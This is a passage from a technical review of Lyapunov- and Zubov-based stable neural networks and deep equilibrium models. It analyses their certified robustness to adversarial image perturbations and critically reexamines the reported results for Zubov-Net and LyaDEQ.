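Like the projection layer of Harting and colleagues, it builds on Zubov's equation. Let W be a continuous function with values from 0 to 1 that is zero only at the equilibrium and approaches 1 at the edge of the region. Suppose that inside the region

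dW/dt = −Φ(h)(1 − W)

where Φ is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere. By Zubov's theorem, the region of attraction is then exactly the set where W < 1.

Luo and colleagues build W from an ordinary Lyapunov function V:

W = 1 − e^(−V)

By the chain rule, dW/dt = (1 − W) · dV/dt, so Zubov's equation reduces to

dV/dt = −Φ(h)

Integrating this along a trajectory that converges to the equilibrium gives

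V(h(0)) = ∫₀^∞ Φ(h(t)) dt

V is therefore the integral of Φ over time along the state's path to the equilibrium. States that start closer to the edge of the region take longer to reach the equilibrium, so V grows without limit towards the edge, where W reaches 1.

The equation dx/dt = x − x³ has a neat solution. Luo and colleagues set Φ to the squared distance to the equilibria, which for positive x is (x − 1)². Solving Zubov's equation gives

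W = ((x − 1)/(x + 1))²

W is 0 at the resting point +1, 0.11 at x = 0.5, 0.67 at x = 0.1 and 0.96 at x = 0.01, and it reaches 1 at x = 0. The squared distance, used as a Lyapunov function, proved convergence only for starting points between 0 and 2, while W proves it for every positive starting point. The mirror image of W does the same for the resting point at −1 and negative starting points, so a classifier that picks the class with the smaller of the two values changes its answer exactly at the border between the two regions.

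### One function per class

Zubov-Net has a fixed centre cᵢ for each class, and Luo and colleagues spread the centres out by the same cosine criterion as SODEF's class vectors. The function for class i is

Vᵢ(h) = σ(g(h − cᵢ, cᵢ) − g(0, cᵢ)) + δ|h − cᵢ|²

This is Manek and Kolter's construction moved from the origin to cᵢ. All classes share one network g, which takes the centre as a second input and has to be convex only in the first. The network computes Wᵢ from Vᵢ, and the probability of class i is proportional to 1/Wᵢ − α, where α is a constant between 0 and 1, so the network predicts the class with the smallest Wᵢ.

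Because each Vᵢ is convex, each region it describes is convex too. Luo and colleagues defend this restriction with a theorem about random points. If N points from one class and M points from the others are uniformly distributed in a d-dimensional cube, the probability that a convex region can contain the first class and exclude the rest is at least

(1 − ((N − 1)/(N + 1))^d)^M

and it is 1 if d is greater than N. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each class and 45,000 in the other nine. With 512 dimensions, for example, the bound is practically zero. The features of a trained network are not uniformly distributed, so the classes may well be separable, but the theorem does not establish it.

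If the alignment were exact, the dynamics would not change any labels, as in the example dx/dt = x − x³ with a threshold at zero. One could therefore remove the dynamics after training. Any benefit would have to come from where training puts the features relative to the region boundaries. Comparing the classifier's labels for h(0) and h(T) would show how close a trained Zubov-Net comes to this case.

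### Training the regions and the dynamics together

Besides the classification loss, Zubov-Net has two losses that shape the regions. The consistency loss is the squared error in Zubov's equation,

(∇Wᵢ · f + Φ(1 − Wᵢ))²

and it trains both f and Wᵢ, so that the region described by Wᵢ matches the one produced by the dynamics. Unlike a Lyapunov loss, it penalises V for falling too fast as well as too slowly. In theory it covers every state in every region. In practice, for each training image, the algorithm evaluates it at ten points along the trajectory and at extra points where the error is larger. It finds these by taking five gradient steps from points on the trajectory in the direction that increases the error.

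The separation loss pushes the regions apart by rewarding high values of the other classes' functions at points on the edge of class i's region. If V_k is strongly convex and its centre lies outside the region, its lowest value on the region is at the edge, so raising that minimum raises V_k throughout the region. Since W barely changes once V is large, Luo and colleagues use 1 − e^(−βV) with β = 0.85 in this loss, which makes the gradient almost four times as large at V = 10.

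Finding points on the edge is easy because V is convex and increases along every ray from the centre. The algorithm moves outwards in steps of 1, and each time it crosses the edge, it reverses direction and halves the step. If the edge is 2.7 from the centre, it tries 1, 2, 3, 2.5, 2.75 and so on. It searches many directions in parallel, most of them roughly towards other classes' centres. Training takes 48.74 seconds per epoch on CIFAR-10, which is longer than for a plain neural ODE but shorter than with the projection. Inference takes almost the same time as in the plain model, because the trained network needs neither the edge points nor any correction.

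Luo and colleagues prove that if the consistency loss is exactly zero, the regions match the dynamics and do not overlap. They also derive a certified radius from this assumption. But this network cannot reach a loss of exactly zero. Each Vᵢ is finite everywhere, so Wᵢ is below 1 everywhere, and every class's region is the whole space. No dynamics can match that, because a state cannot converge to several equilibria at once. In practice, the edge of a region has to be a surface where W is just below 1, or where 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to 1, which happens once V exceeds about 17. The consistency loss levelled off at around 0.03 in training. The network can approach the ideal case that the theorems describe, but they do not give error bounds for a loss of 0.03.

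### The classifier contributed more than the stability losses

Luo and colleagues trained versions of Zubov-Net without some of the losses. The table gives clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the average accuracy over five kinds of image corruption and five attacks with a limit of 8/255, in per cent.

| Losses used | Clean | Average under perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 90.87 | 64.53 |
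| Classification and separation | 91.05 | 65.69 |
| Classification and consistency | 90.74 | 65.72 |
| All three | 91.29 | 67.05 |

Each of the two extra losses adds about 1.2 points on its own, and together they add 2.5. Luo and colleagues conclude that the separation loss mainly protects against attacks and the consistency loss against random noise. Their results hardly support this distinction. Under PGD, for example, the network scored 58.36% without the separation loss and 58.31% without the consistency loss.

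A plain neural ODE averages 58.2% on the same ten perturbations. Even without a loss connecting it to the dynamics, Zubov-Net's classifier averages 64.53%, which is more than six points higher and above every other stable network in the paper. Over a third of that gain comes from the Jitter attack alone, where accuracy rises from 18.32% to 42.94%. Replacing the classifier's network with a separate convex network for each class gave an average of 65.07%, two points below the full model.

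When Luo and colleagues varied the integration time T from 1 to 10, the average moved between 65.3% and 67.7% without a steady trend. If the motion towards the equilibrium provided much of the protection, a longer integration time should have helped. The lack of a trend is what one would expect if the position of the features matters more than their motion.

Zubov-Net's advantage over other stable networks also depends on the dataset. Its lead over the next best method, averaged over five attacks at two perturbation limits, was 6.17 points on CIFAR-10, but only 0.43 on CIFAR-100 and 0.05 on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Under random corruptions, its lead was largest on CIFAR-100, at 1.58 points, compared with 1.11 on CIFAR-10 and 0.39 on Tiny-ImageNet.

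Luo and colleagues suggest that well-separated regions become harder to achieve as the number of classes grows. This may be because the number of pairs to separate grows quickly, from 45 with ten classes to 4,950 with 100 and 19,900 with 200, while the boundary sampling covers only 30 classes per epoch. Crowded centres are probably not the reason, because if the hidden state has enough dimensions, centres at a given distance from the origin are only about 5% closer together with 200 classes than with ten.

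## Does the method carry over to deep equilibrium models?

A deep equilibrium model applies a single layer to its own output until the state stops changing, then uses that state to classify the input. Lyapunov theory seems to suit such a network even better than a neural ODE, which may stop long before it reaches an equilibrium. Chu and colleagues built LyaDEQ, a deep equilibrium model with a Lyapunov function. They reported that it reached 43.96% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a PGD attack, compared with 11.12% for a plain deep equilibrium model.

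However, the image is part of the equation that defines the equilibrium. An attacker who changes the image therefore moves the equilibrium, and stability alone does not limit how far it moves.

### One layer, applied until nothing changes

Let G be the layer, x the input and h the hidden state. The simplest procedure starts at h = 0 and repeatedly replaces h with G(h, x). If the states settle, their limit satisfies

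h* = G(h*, x)

In practice, a solver such as Broyden's method or Anderson acceleration uses the previous steps to reach h* sooner. Training does not have to store the intermediate states, so memory use does not grow with the number of iterations.

To see how h* responds to the input, change x by a small amount dx and differentiate both sides. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of G with respect to h, and B the matrix of derivatives with respect to x. Then dh* = J dh* + B dx, so

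dh* = (I − J)⁻¹B dx

A gradient attack uses this formula to decide how to change the image, and training uses the same formula with the weights in place of x. The formula is correct only if the solver has reached a fixed point, and an unrestricted layer may not have one.

Chu and colleagues bring in Lyapunov theory by treating the model as the differential equation

dh/dt = G(h, x) − h

The velocity is zero exactly at the fixed points, so these are the equilibria.

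### The attacker moves the equilibrium

Suppose the state and the input are single numbers and G(h, x) = 0.9h + x. The differential equation is then dh/dt = −0.1h + x, and its equilibrium is h* = 10x. For x = 1, the Lyapunov function V = (h − 10)² falls at the rate 0.2V, so the equilibrium is stable and every starting state converges to it exponentially.

If an attacker changes x from 1 to 1.1, the equilibrium moves from 10 to 11, a change ten times as large. Stability guarantees that the solver finds the new equilibrium, but not that it returns to the old one. Faster convergence does not guarantee a smaller change either. With G(h, x) = 0.5h + 100x, the state converges five times as fast, but the equilibrium is 200x, so the same attack moves it by 20 instead of 1.

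Chu and colleagues argue that if the fixed points are stable, the fixed point for a perturbed input stays in the same stable neighbourhood as the one for the clean input. Lyapunov's theorem proves this when the starting state is displaced and the dynamics stay the same. But in a deep equilibrium model the starting state is usually zero for every image, so the attacker does not displace it.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models with Explicit Regulations*, split the gap between a clean and a perturbed run into two parts. At each iteration, the layer carries forward the gap that already exists, and the changed input adds to it. Suppose the layer shrinks gaps in h by at least a factor ρ < 1 and multiplies changes in x by at most b. Then

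new gap ≤ ρ · old gap + bε

Both runs start at zero, so the gap can never exceed

bε(1 + ρ + ρ² + …) = bε/(1 − ρ)

A stable layer limits the gap carried over from the previous iteration, but the attacker's perturbation of the input x is added again at every iteration. If the layer computes 0.9h + x and the perturbation is ε = 0.1, the gap between the clean and perturbed states is 0.1 after one iteration, 0.19 after two and 0.271 after three, and it approaches 1.

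*Mutual Equilibrium* (2026) gives a similar bound for small perturbations of any smooth layer: the norm of (I − J)⁻¹ times the norm of B times the size of the perturbation. A strongly contracting layer helps keep the first factor small, but Lyapunov stability does not limit B.

*SILVA Networks as Structured Implicit Layers and Vector Attractors* (2026) gives some evidence that stability at the fixed point is a poor guide to robustness. Its experiment measured the spectral radius of J, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, in twenty networks trained on handwritten digits. Plain iteration converges near a fixed point if this number is below 1. The radii did not correctly rank the networks by how fast they lost accuracy as noise replaced more of the pixels, although networks with a radius closer to 1 might be expected to lose it faster. The test used only random noise, and attacks might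 have given a different result.

### Limiting how far the equilibrium can move

Monotone deep equilibrium models restrict the weights so that exactly one fixed point exists. A typical layer has the form

h* = ReLU(Wh* + Ux + b)

where b is now a vector of biases. The restriction is that for some margin m > 0, every vector δ satisfies

δ · (I − W)δ ≥ m|δ|²

This restriction is mainly meant to make the model well defined. *Certified Comparative Statics for Conservation-Law Equilibrium Layers* (2026) therefore treats the work on monotone models as proof that a fixed point exists and is unique, not as a description of how it responds to the input. But the margin also limits how far the fixed point can move when the input changes.

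Let δ be the difference between the fixed points for two inputs x and x′, and let d be the difference between the corresponding arguments of ReLU. ReLU never reverses or enlarges a difference, so δᵢ² ≤ δᵢdᵢ in every coordinate. Adding up the coordinates gives

|δ|² ≤ δ · d = δ · Wδ + δ · U(x − x′)

Moving the term with W to the left and applying the margin gives m|δ|² ≤ |δ| · ‖U‖ · |x − x′|, where ‖U‖ is the largest factor by which U stretches a vector. Hence

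|δ| ≤ (‖U‖/m)|x − x′|

This limits how far the equilibrium itself can move, which Lyapunov stability does not do. The margin m also limits the effect of changes to the weights W. *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (2026) proves that a small change in W moves the fixed point by at most |h*|/m times the size of the change, which matters when engineers round the weights to save memory.

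A bound in the L2 norm can still leave a network open to L-infinity attacks. *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification* (2021) tested a monotone model on 100 inputs. With an L2 limit of 0.1, it certified all 99 inputs that the model classified correctly. With an L-infinity limit of 0.1, it certified none, and PGD found adversarial examples for 85%. On an image of 28 by 28 pixels, this L-infinity limit allows a perturbation with an L2 norm up to 28 times the L2 limit.

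Interval bound propagation works directly with the L-infinity norm. It replaces each input value x with the interval from x − ε to x + ε and computes an interval that must contain each output. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no attack within ε can change the predicted class. Wei and Kolter developed IBP-MonDEQ, which adapts this method to monotone models. *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (2026) notes that IBP-MonDEQ also keeps the guarantee of a unique fixed point.

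However, the intervals can be much too wide. For example, G(h, x) = −0.5h + x has the fixed point x/1.5. When x varies by ±ε, the fixed point varies over a range of width 1.33ε. Interval propagation does not account for both ends coming from the same h, so the width w that it computes satisfies w = 0.5w + 2ε. This gives w = 4ε, three times the true width. With −2h in place of −0.5h, the layer is still monotone and has the fixed point x/3, but the width equation becomes w = 2w + 2ε, which has no positive solution. Interval bounds therefore need a tighter restriction on the weights than monotonicity does.

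*Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Serialized Random Smoothing* (2024) uses random smoothing, a different kind of certificate that LyaDEQ does not have. Random smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote.

### What LyaDEQ's Lyapunov module computes

LyaDEQ has four parts. For CIFAR-10, a 20-layer residual network reduces each image to 64 features. These features replace x in the fixed-point equation, which Anderson acceleration solves. The Lyapunov module then applies Manek and Kolter's projection, with their convex V and η = 1. Finally, an orthogonal layer produces the scores.

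Chu and colleagues state that the module makes the model's fixed points exponentially stable. Their equation (4), however, applies the projection at the fixed point h*, where the proposed velocity is already zero. The violation is then

∇V(h*) · 0 + cV(h*) = cV(h*)

This V has its minimum at the origin and is positive everywhere else. Unless h* happens to be the origin, the violation is positive, and the projection returns

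−cV(h*)∇V(h*)/|∇V(h*)|²

This velocity is not zero, so h* is not an equilibrium of the corrected dynamics. Only the origin can be an equilibrium, because V has to decrease everywhere else.

For example, let V = |h|², c = 1 and h* = (3, 4). Then V is 25, its gradient is (6, 8), and the module returns (−1.5, −2). With this V, the module multiplies every fixed point by −c/2. Like the uniform contraction of dh/dt = −h, this does not make the classifier more robust. With a learned V, the module is a more complicated function of h*, but it is still an ordinary layer applied after the attacker has moved the fixed point.

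The "base dynamics" in equation (4) could also be read as the solver's output h* instead of the zero velocity, but for V = |h|² the projection again returns −(c/2)h*. Another reading is that the network follows the corrected dynamics until they come to rest. LyaDEQ's clean accuracy of 87.87% on CIFAR-10 rules this out, because every image would then end at the origin and receive the same answer. The paper does not link to public code that would show which calculation the experiments used.

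Centring V on h* instead of the origin would remove the contradiction, since h* could then be a stable equilibrium. But h* depends on the image, so an attacker who perturbs the image would also move the centre of V. Under all of these readings, Lyapunov's theorem fails to explain why LyaDEQ should be robust. Any real gain would have to come from the module acting as an extra layer, for instance by changing what the feature extractor learns.

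### Accuracy that hardly depends on the size of the attack

The table gives Chu and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10 under PGD, in per cent.

| Model | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain deep equilibrium model | 87.71 | 33.37 | 22.87 | 16.81 | 11.12 |
| With orthogonal layer only | 87.62 | 32.67 | 22.07 | 15.92 | 10.89 |
| With Lyapunov module only | 87.80 | 47.09 | 46.94 | 46.70 | 46.12 |
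| LyaDEQ, with both | 87.87 | 45.04 | 44.81 | 44.50 | 43.96 |
| IBP-MonDEQ | 80.25 | 27.59 | 26.21 | 25.04 | 23.58 |

LyaDEQ's accuracy falls 43 points between the clean images and a perturbation limit of 2/255, but only one more point between 2/255 and 8/255. Chu and colleagues regard it as a strength that accuracy depends so little on the size of the attack. This pattern is strange for a defence based on stable neighbourhoods, which should protect against small perturbations and fail against large ones. About half the correctly classified images would have to have a safety margin below 2/255, and nearly all the others a margin above 8/255.

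The plain model, without the Lyapunov module, shows the same pattern. On handwritten digits, its accuracy falls from 96.99% to 45.98% when pixels change by up to two grey levels (ε = 2/255), and is still 45.23% at 8/255. The evaluation may have damaged the images regardless of ε, for example by clipping pixel values to the wrong range. Running the attack with ε = 0 would test this, since it should leave clean accuracy unchanged.

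The attacks also used few steps. Each step moved each pixel by 1/255, and the paper's formula gives 2, 5, 7 and 10 steps for the four limits. PGD started from a random point within the limit, so at the 2/255 limit, two steps often could not take a pixel to the opposite end of its allowed range.

Chu and colleagues also tested conventional networks, which serve as a control. Under the same PGD attack at 8/255, an ordinary 56-layer residual network kept 36.58% accuracy, and two other standard networks kept 36.46% and 35.11%. Networks without a defence should do far worse. In *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models* (2022), Yang, Pang and Liu attacked a conventionally trained deep equilibrium model with ten steps of PGD, and its accuracy fell from 92.53% to zero. Ten steps can therefore be enough to defeat an undefended model, so the low step count is probably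 not the only weakness in the LyaDEQ tests. At 2/255, the ordinary residual network was more accurate than LyaDEQ, at 52.70% against 45.04%.

The results with adversarial training are also hard to believe. Chu and colleagues trained LyaDEQ with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions for clean and attacked images. At 8/255, LyaDEQ's accuracy was 72.42% under the iterated fast gradient sign method but 48.33% under PGD. The two attacks use the same number and size of steps and differ mainly in PGD's random start, which should not change accuracy by 24 points. With PGD-based adversarial training, LyaDEQ's accuracy under PGD was 60.23%. Yang, Pang and Liu list 56.60% under ten-step PGD for an adversarially trained network with 48 million parameters, much larger than LyaDEQ's 20-layer feature extractor.

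### The orthogonal layer helps on some datasets

The orthogonal layer's effect depends on the dataset and sometimes on the attack. The table gives LyaDEQ's accuracy at 8/255, in per cent.

| Dataset | PGD, without layer | PGD, with layer | Iterated sign method, without layer | Iterated sign method, with layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 23.23 | 50.35 | 23.25 | 50.43 |
| House numbers | 65.60 | 70.47 | 71.42 | 67.81 |
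| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 43.96 | 43.45 | 45.80 |
| CIFAR-100 | 18.18 | 19.55 | 21.07 | 23.35 |

On both CIFAR-10 and the house-number dataset, the layer appears to help under one of the two attacks but not the other. The differences between results with and without the layer are no larger than those between two nearly identical attacks, so they are weak evidence either way.

The improvement on handwritten digits is large, but most of it only recovers accuracy lost by adding the Lyapunov module. The plain model scored 45.23% under PGD, and adding the module alone cut that by almost half. Adding the orthogonal layer alone reduced it to 29.53%. Only the combination beat the plain model, by five points. Chu and colleagues attribute the module's poor result to fixed points of different classes lying too close together. But an orthogonal layer cannot move these points apart, so it would have to help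 through its effect on training.

IBP-MonDEQ kept 94.57% accuracy on the same digits at 8/255, far more than LyaDEQ. It did worse than LyaDEQ on the other datasets, with 52.04% on house numbers and 7.04% on CIFAR-100, which Chu and colleagues attribute to these images being more complex. IBP-MonDEQ also had lower clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, 44.78% against 61.30%, as one might expect from a model with tightly restricted weights. If the attacks were too weak, the measured accuracy under attack would be too high for all the models, perhaps by different amounts.

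### How to attack a model that hides its path

Yang, Pang and Liu explain why standard attacks can fail on deep equilibrium models. The usual gradient is computed from the fixed-point equation and does not account for the steps the solver took. If the solver stops early, the equation does not hold and the gradient is wrong. In the example with 0.9h + x, plain iteration reaches about 5.7x after eight steps, so the true gradient is about 5.7, but the fixed-point equation gives 10. With many dimensions, the gradient may also point in the wrong direction.

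This happened in one of their adversarially trained models, which ran the solver for only eight iterations. The difference between the state and the layer's next output was still more than 75% of that output's length, so the model had not found a fixed point at all. Its accuracy depended almost entirely on the attack:

| Test on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| Clean images | 78.24 |
| PGD with the usual gradient, 10 steps | 79.97 |
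| PGD with the usual gradient, 1,000 steps | 80.10 |
| PGD with an unrolled gradient, 10 steps | 37.07 |
| PGD with an unrolled gradient, 1,000 steps | 36.39 |
| Square, an attack that needs no gradients | 5.95 |

The usual attack raised accuracy slightly, and running it for a hundred times as many steps made no difference. This is gradient masking, where adversarial inputs exist but the gradient does not lead to them. The unrolled gradient is computed by applying the layer a few more times and differentiating through those steps. This works even if the state is not a fixed point.

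Even when the solver converges, its intermediate states can make a model look more robust than it is. Yang, Pang and Liu found that these states seemed much more robust than the final one, which suggests stopping the solver early as a defence. In a model that ran for 50 iterations, an early state kept 75.25% accuracy under an attack on the final state. When they estimated gradients for the intermediate states and used them in the attack, accuracy fell to 12.44%.

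They then compared the defences by their accuracy under the strongest attack on each, and averaging the intermediate states worked best. With about 10 million parameters, an adversarially trained deep equilibrium model reached 47.12%, against 48.51% for a residual network of the same size. With 48 million, the scores were 51.70% and 52.19%. Settling at an equilibrium therefore gave no clear advantage over ordinary layers once both had adversarial training and the attacks accounted for the solver.

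### Training the whole path

Adversarial training normally computes the loss only at the final state. In a later paper, Yang, Li and colleagues computed it at a randomly chosen intermediate state instead, so that the whole path had to resist the attack. Because the input enters at every iteration, they could also adjust it between iterations. After every second iteration, their method changes the input in ten small gradient steps, within 8/255, to make the network's prediction more certain, because attacked images tend to produce less certain predictions than clean ones.

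They tested each model with PGD attacks based on 144 different gradient estimates, which varied the intermediate state, the number of unrolled steps and the damping. The strongest attacks usually started near the middle of the path. With TRADES, the two methods together raised the worst-case accuracy from 50.33% to 51.50%. A residual network of similar size reached 49.14%. The gain was about one point, whereas Chu and colleagues reported a gain of 33 points for the Lyapunov module under much weaker attacks.

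The same combination did worse with PGD-based adversarial training. Its accuracy was 54.91% under ordinary PGD, 49.22% under the strongest attack on an intermediate state and 43.79% under AutoAttack. The model without the two methods scored 50.55% under ordinary PGD and 47.58% in the worst case. Testing only with ordinary PGD would therefore have shown a gain of more than four points, although the combination lowered worst-case accuracy by almost four.

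Mansingh, Kucer and colleagues (2024), in *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained with Equilibrium Propagation?*, found more encouraging results in a related network. Its layers have feedback connections, and its state settles according to an energy function while the image stays fixed. Every step is differentiable, so an attacker can compute gradients through the whole process. Averaged over several attacks, including AutoAttack and Square, and over all attack strengths, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 58%. A similar network without feedback scored 43%, and adversarially trained versions scored 60% to 61%. An average over attack strengths can hide very low accuracy under the strongest ones, but the comparison suggests that a network that settles can gain some robustness without adversarial training. Mansingh and colleagues do not extend this finding to deep equilibrium models, which they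 say are not robust on their own.

No one appears to have repeated the LyaDEQ experiments with attacks of this strength. *SILVA Networks as Structured Implicit Layers and Vector Attractors* cites a reported benefit of imposing Lyapunov stability on deep equilibrium models, but its own experiment measured stability without imposing it. A retest of LyaDEQ would need the Square attack, unrolled gradients and a check that the solver converges on attacked images. It should also replace the Lyapunov module with an ordinary layer of the same size, since the published equations give no reason to expect the two to behave differently.

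## When does a stable hidden state guarantee robustness to a changed input?

Lyapunov's theorem describes what happens when something displaces the hidden state and the equation of motion stays the same, but an attacker changes the input image. The proof applies to such an attack only if several further conditions all hold.

### From changed pixels to an unchanged answer

Take the usual design, in which a feature extractor φ computes the starting state and the dynamics do not depend on the image. Let V be a Lyapunov function for the equilibrium of the correct class, and suppose that:

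- φ stretches distances by at most a factor L_φ
- V changes by at most L_V times the distance moved
- dV/dt ≤ −cV at every state where V is below some value k
- the classifier gives the right answer whenever V(h(T)) is below some value m

An input perturbation of size ε moves the starting state by at most L_φε, which raises V by at most L_V L_φ ε. If V is still below k, the perturbed state is in the region where V falls, and by time T it has fallen to at most (V(h(0)) + L_V L_φ ε)e^(−cT). The answer is right if this is below m. Both requirements hold if

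ε < (min(k, m·e^(cT)) − V(h(0))) / (L_V L_φ)

so the right-hand side is a certified radius. The first term in the minimum is the size of the region and the second is the effect of stopping early. Suppose k = 1, m = 0.1 and V(h(0)) = 0.2. If cT = 5, the region is the tighter limit and the numerator is 0.8. If cT = 1, the state has too little time to settle, and the numerator drops to 0.07.

The denominator is hard to reduce. Rescaling the features doesn't change the radius, because L_φ and L_V change by reciprocal factors. The radius grows only if the extractor becomes less sensitive relative to the size of the region. This is also hard to prove, because the simplest bound on L_φ is the product of the bounds for the individual layers. If each of eighteen layers stretches distances by at most 1.5, that product is almost 1,500, even if no real perturbation grows that much.

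The designs differ in which of these conditions they establish:

| Condition | Projection | SODEF | LyaNet | Zubov-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded growth of the input perturbation | Not addressed | Not addressed | Assumed | Assumed |
| Perturbed start in the correct class's region | Not addressed, since all classes share one region | Encouraged | Fixed start for every image | Encouraged |
| Decrease throughout the region | Proved | Encouraged at training features | Encouraged at sampled states | Encouraged at sampled states |
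| Long enough T | Rate proved | Not addressed | Follows from the rate c | Not needed if regions match labels |
| Accurate solver | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed |

"Assumed" in the first row means only that some finite constant exists. Almost any standard network has one, but it can be far too large to give a useful radius.

The last row deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a solver's error can change the predicted class. Under the equation dx/dt = x − x³, a state that starts at 2 settles at +1. One Euler step of length 0.5 instead takes it from 2 to 2 + 0.5 · (2 − 8) = −1, the resting point of the other class, where it stays.

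Smaller steps remove this particular error. Luu and Jost (2025), in *Strong Lyapunov functions for rough systems*, proved a general result of this kind for dynamics with a bounded Lipschitz constant, even under random noise. As the step length goes to zero, the set of states that an Euler scheme approaches in the long run converges to the true set. This is not quite enough for a classifier, because the result gives no bound on how small the step must be. Also, a system with two resting points can have the right long-run states while some starting states go to the wrong resting point.

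The choice of solver had a modest effect on Zubov-Net. Luo and colleagues report that its CIFAR-10 accuracy, averaged over ten corruptions and attacks, was 65.30% with Euler steps of 0.1 and 67.41% with an adaptive solver at a tolerance of 0.001. Discrete steps may have caused a more serious problem in LyaNet's second training algorithm, which compares V at successive points on the computed trajectory. Networks trained this way were no more robust than conventional ones under the L-infinity attack, and Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues suspect that the points were too far apart for the continuous-time guarantee to apply.

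### Zubov-Net's certified radius

For Zubov-Net, Luo and colleagues derive the radius

ε* = (1 − W_y(h(0))) / (L_φ L_W)

where W_y is the function for the correct class y, and L_W limits how fast it can change. This is the formula above with W_y in place of V and k = 1. The proof is equally short. The perturbation raises W_y by less than 1 − W_y(h(0)), so the perturbed state starts where W_y is below 1, which is the region of attraction of class y. Time does not appear because Luo and colleagues assume a consistency loss of exactly zero, in which case every state in the region of class y gets the label y, whenever the network stops.

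Suppose, for illustration, that W_y(h(0)) = 0.2, L_φ = 50 and L_W = 1. These values are invented, but an L_φ of 50 would be good for an ordinary feature extractor. The radius is then 0.8/50 = 0.016 in the L2 norm. On a CIFAR-10 image, this covers changing at most 16 of the 3,072 values by one brightness step out of 255 each.

An L-infinity perturbation of 8/255 can have an L2 norm of 1.74, about 109 times the certified radius. Certifying robustness to a perturbation that large with the same W_y and L_W would require L_φ to be at most 0.46, so the extractor would have to shrink every difference between images by more than half. Even the usual L2 limit of 0.5 would require L_φ to be at most 1.6. A network could still resist attacks far beyond its certified radius, but showing this would require a different argument or an experiment.

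The assumption of zero loss causes a worse problem than a small radius. The theorem's conclusion is that the perturbed state ends where W_y is below 1. In a real Zubov-Net, every W is below 1 everywhere, so the conclusion holds for every input, including images the network misclassifies, and gives no information about the label.

A valid certificate for the trained network has to compare W_y with its strongest competitor W_k at time T. If f changes by at most L_f times the distance between two states, two trajectories can move apart by at most a factor e^(L_f T). Each of the two functions can change by L_W times the resulting distance, which gives the radius

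(W_k(h(T)) − W_y(h(T))) / (2 L_W L_φ e^(L_f T))

With a difference of 0.8 between the two functions, L_f = 1, T = 1, and the other values as before, the certified radius is about 0.003. If L_f is 5, it is about 0.00005. This certificate doesn't require stability, and it includes the exponential factor because we don't know whether the dynamics contract. Proving that they do would remove the factor, so a proof of stability would be valuable, and a low training loss can't replace it.

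### When the image is part of the equation

In LyaNet, every trajectory starts at the origin and the image determines the dynamics. An attacker therefore cannot push the state out of its region at time 0, but the changed image alters the state's velocity until the network stops. As in a deep equilibrium model, a stable system may then settle in a different state.

Suppose the velocity changes by at most L_f times the change in the image. (L_f now refers to the image, not the state.) V then falls more slowly than it should by at most L_V L_f ε, so along the perturbed trajectory

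dV/dt ≤ −cV + L_V L_f ε

Integrating as before gives

V(h(1)) ≤ V(h(0))e^(−c) + (L_V L_f ε/c)(1 − e^(−c))

The first term fades as the state converges, but the second remains because the perturbation keeps acting on the state. However long the network runs, the bound on V never falls below L_V L_f ε/c.

LyaNet's V is the classification loss, and the answer is certain to be right when it is below log 2. Theorem 3 of the LyaNet paper combines the two facts. If V(h(0))e^(−c) is at most δ, the perturbed image gets the correct answer as long as

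δ ≤ log 2 − (L_V L_f ε/c)(1 − e^(−c))

With ten classes and equal starting probabilities, the rate of about 1.2 that was enough for clean images allows no perturbation. At c = 5, δ is 0.016 and the largest allowed ε is about 3.4/(L_V L_f). Certifying ε = 8/255 would then require L_V L_f to be at most 109.

How easy that is depends on which norm L_f refers to. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues state the theorem for L-infinity perturbations and remark that the choice of norm is arbitrary, because all norms on a finite-dimensional space are equivalent. But this equivalence holds only up to a constant, which for a CIFAR-10 image can be as large as √3072, about 55. If L_f is a bound for the L2 norm, as Lipschitz bounds for networks usually are, L_V L_f has to be just under 2.

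Raising c by scaling up the velocities does not help either. Making them all ten times as large multiplies both c and L_f by ten, so their ratio, which is what matters, stays the same.

The proof also needs the inequality dV/dt ≤ −cV to hold for the clean image's dynamics at the states that the perturbed trajectory visits. A Lyapunov loss of zero establishes the inequality only along the clean trajectories of training images, and a finite number of samples cannot establish it at the other states. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues describe δ as the loss on the clean image, so that a more accurate network has a stronger guarantee. But δ must also be at least V(h(0))e^(−c), so a low final loss does not strengthen the guarantee unless V has been proven to fall fast enough.

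A proof for the unperturbed system did not make the simulated Segway robust to small changes. Its equations contain eleven physical constants besides gravity, and these are the perturbed input, as the image is for a classifier. Huang and colleagues varied each constant by up to 2% and searched for the combinations and starting states most likely to drive the vehicle out of its safe set. The controller trained on the edge of that set had been proved safe for the original constants, but it kept only 68.9% of trajectories inside the set when the constants were varied.

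Adding adversarially chosen constants to the training raised this to 100%. Huang and colleagues could then prove that the vehicle stays in the safe set for every combination of constants within 2% of the original values. The proof took 3,285 seconds, compared with 3.1 seconds for the original constants alone.

### Proving the condition on a boundary

In FI-ODE's image classifier, the hidden state is a list of class probabilities, which start out equal for every image. V_y is 1 minus the lead of class y over its strongest competitor, and the region for class y is where V_y is at most 1. The starting state has V_y = 1 for every class, so it lies where all the regions meet. If the velocity points inward along the whole boundary of the correct region, forward invariance keeps the state in that region, and the answer is right whenever the network stops. This boundary condition replaces two conditions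 from the chain, a large enough T and decrease throughout the region.

A changed image alters the velocity, so pointing inward is not enough by itself. Huang and colleagues require a margin at every boundary state:

∇V_y(h) · f(h, x) ≤ −L_V L_f ε

The perturbation can raise the left side by at most L_V L_f ε, so V_y still cannot increase at the boundary. The margin is useful only if L_V and L_f are small. For this V_y, L_V is √2 because the lead is the difference between two entries, and orthogonal layers make L_f equal to 1. For the CIFAR-10 limit of ε = 0.141, V_y must therefore fall at a rate of at least 0.2 at every boundary state.

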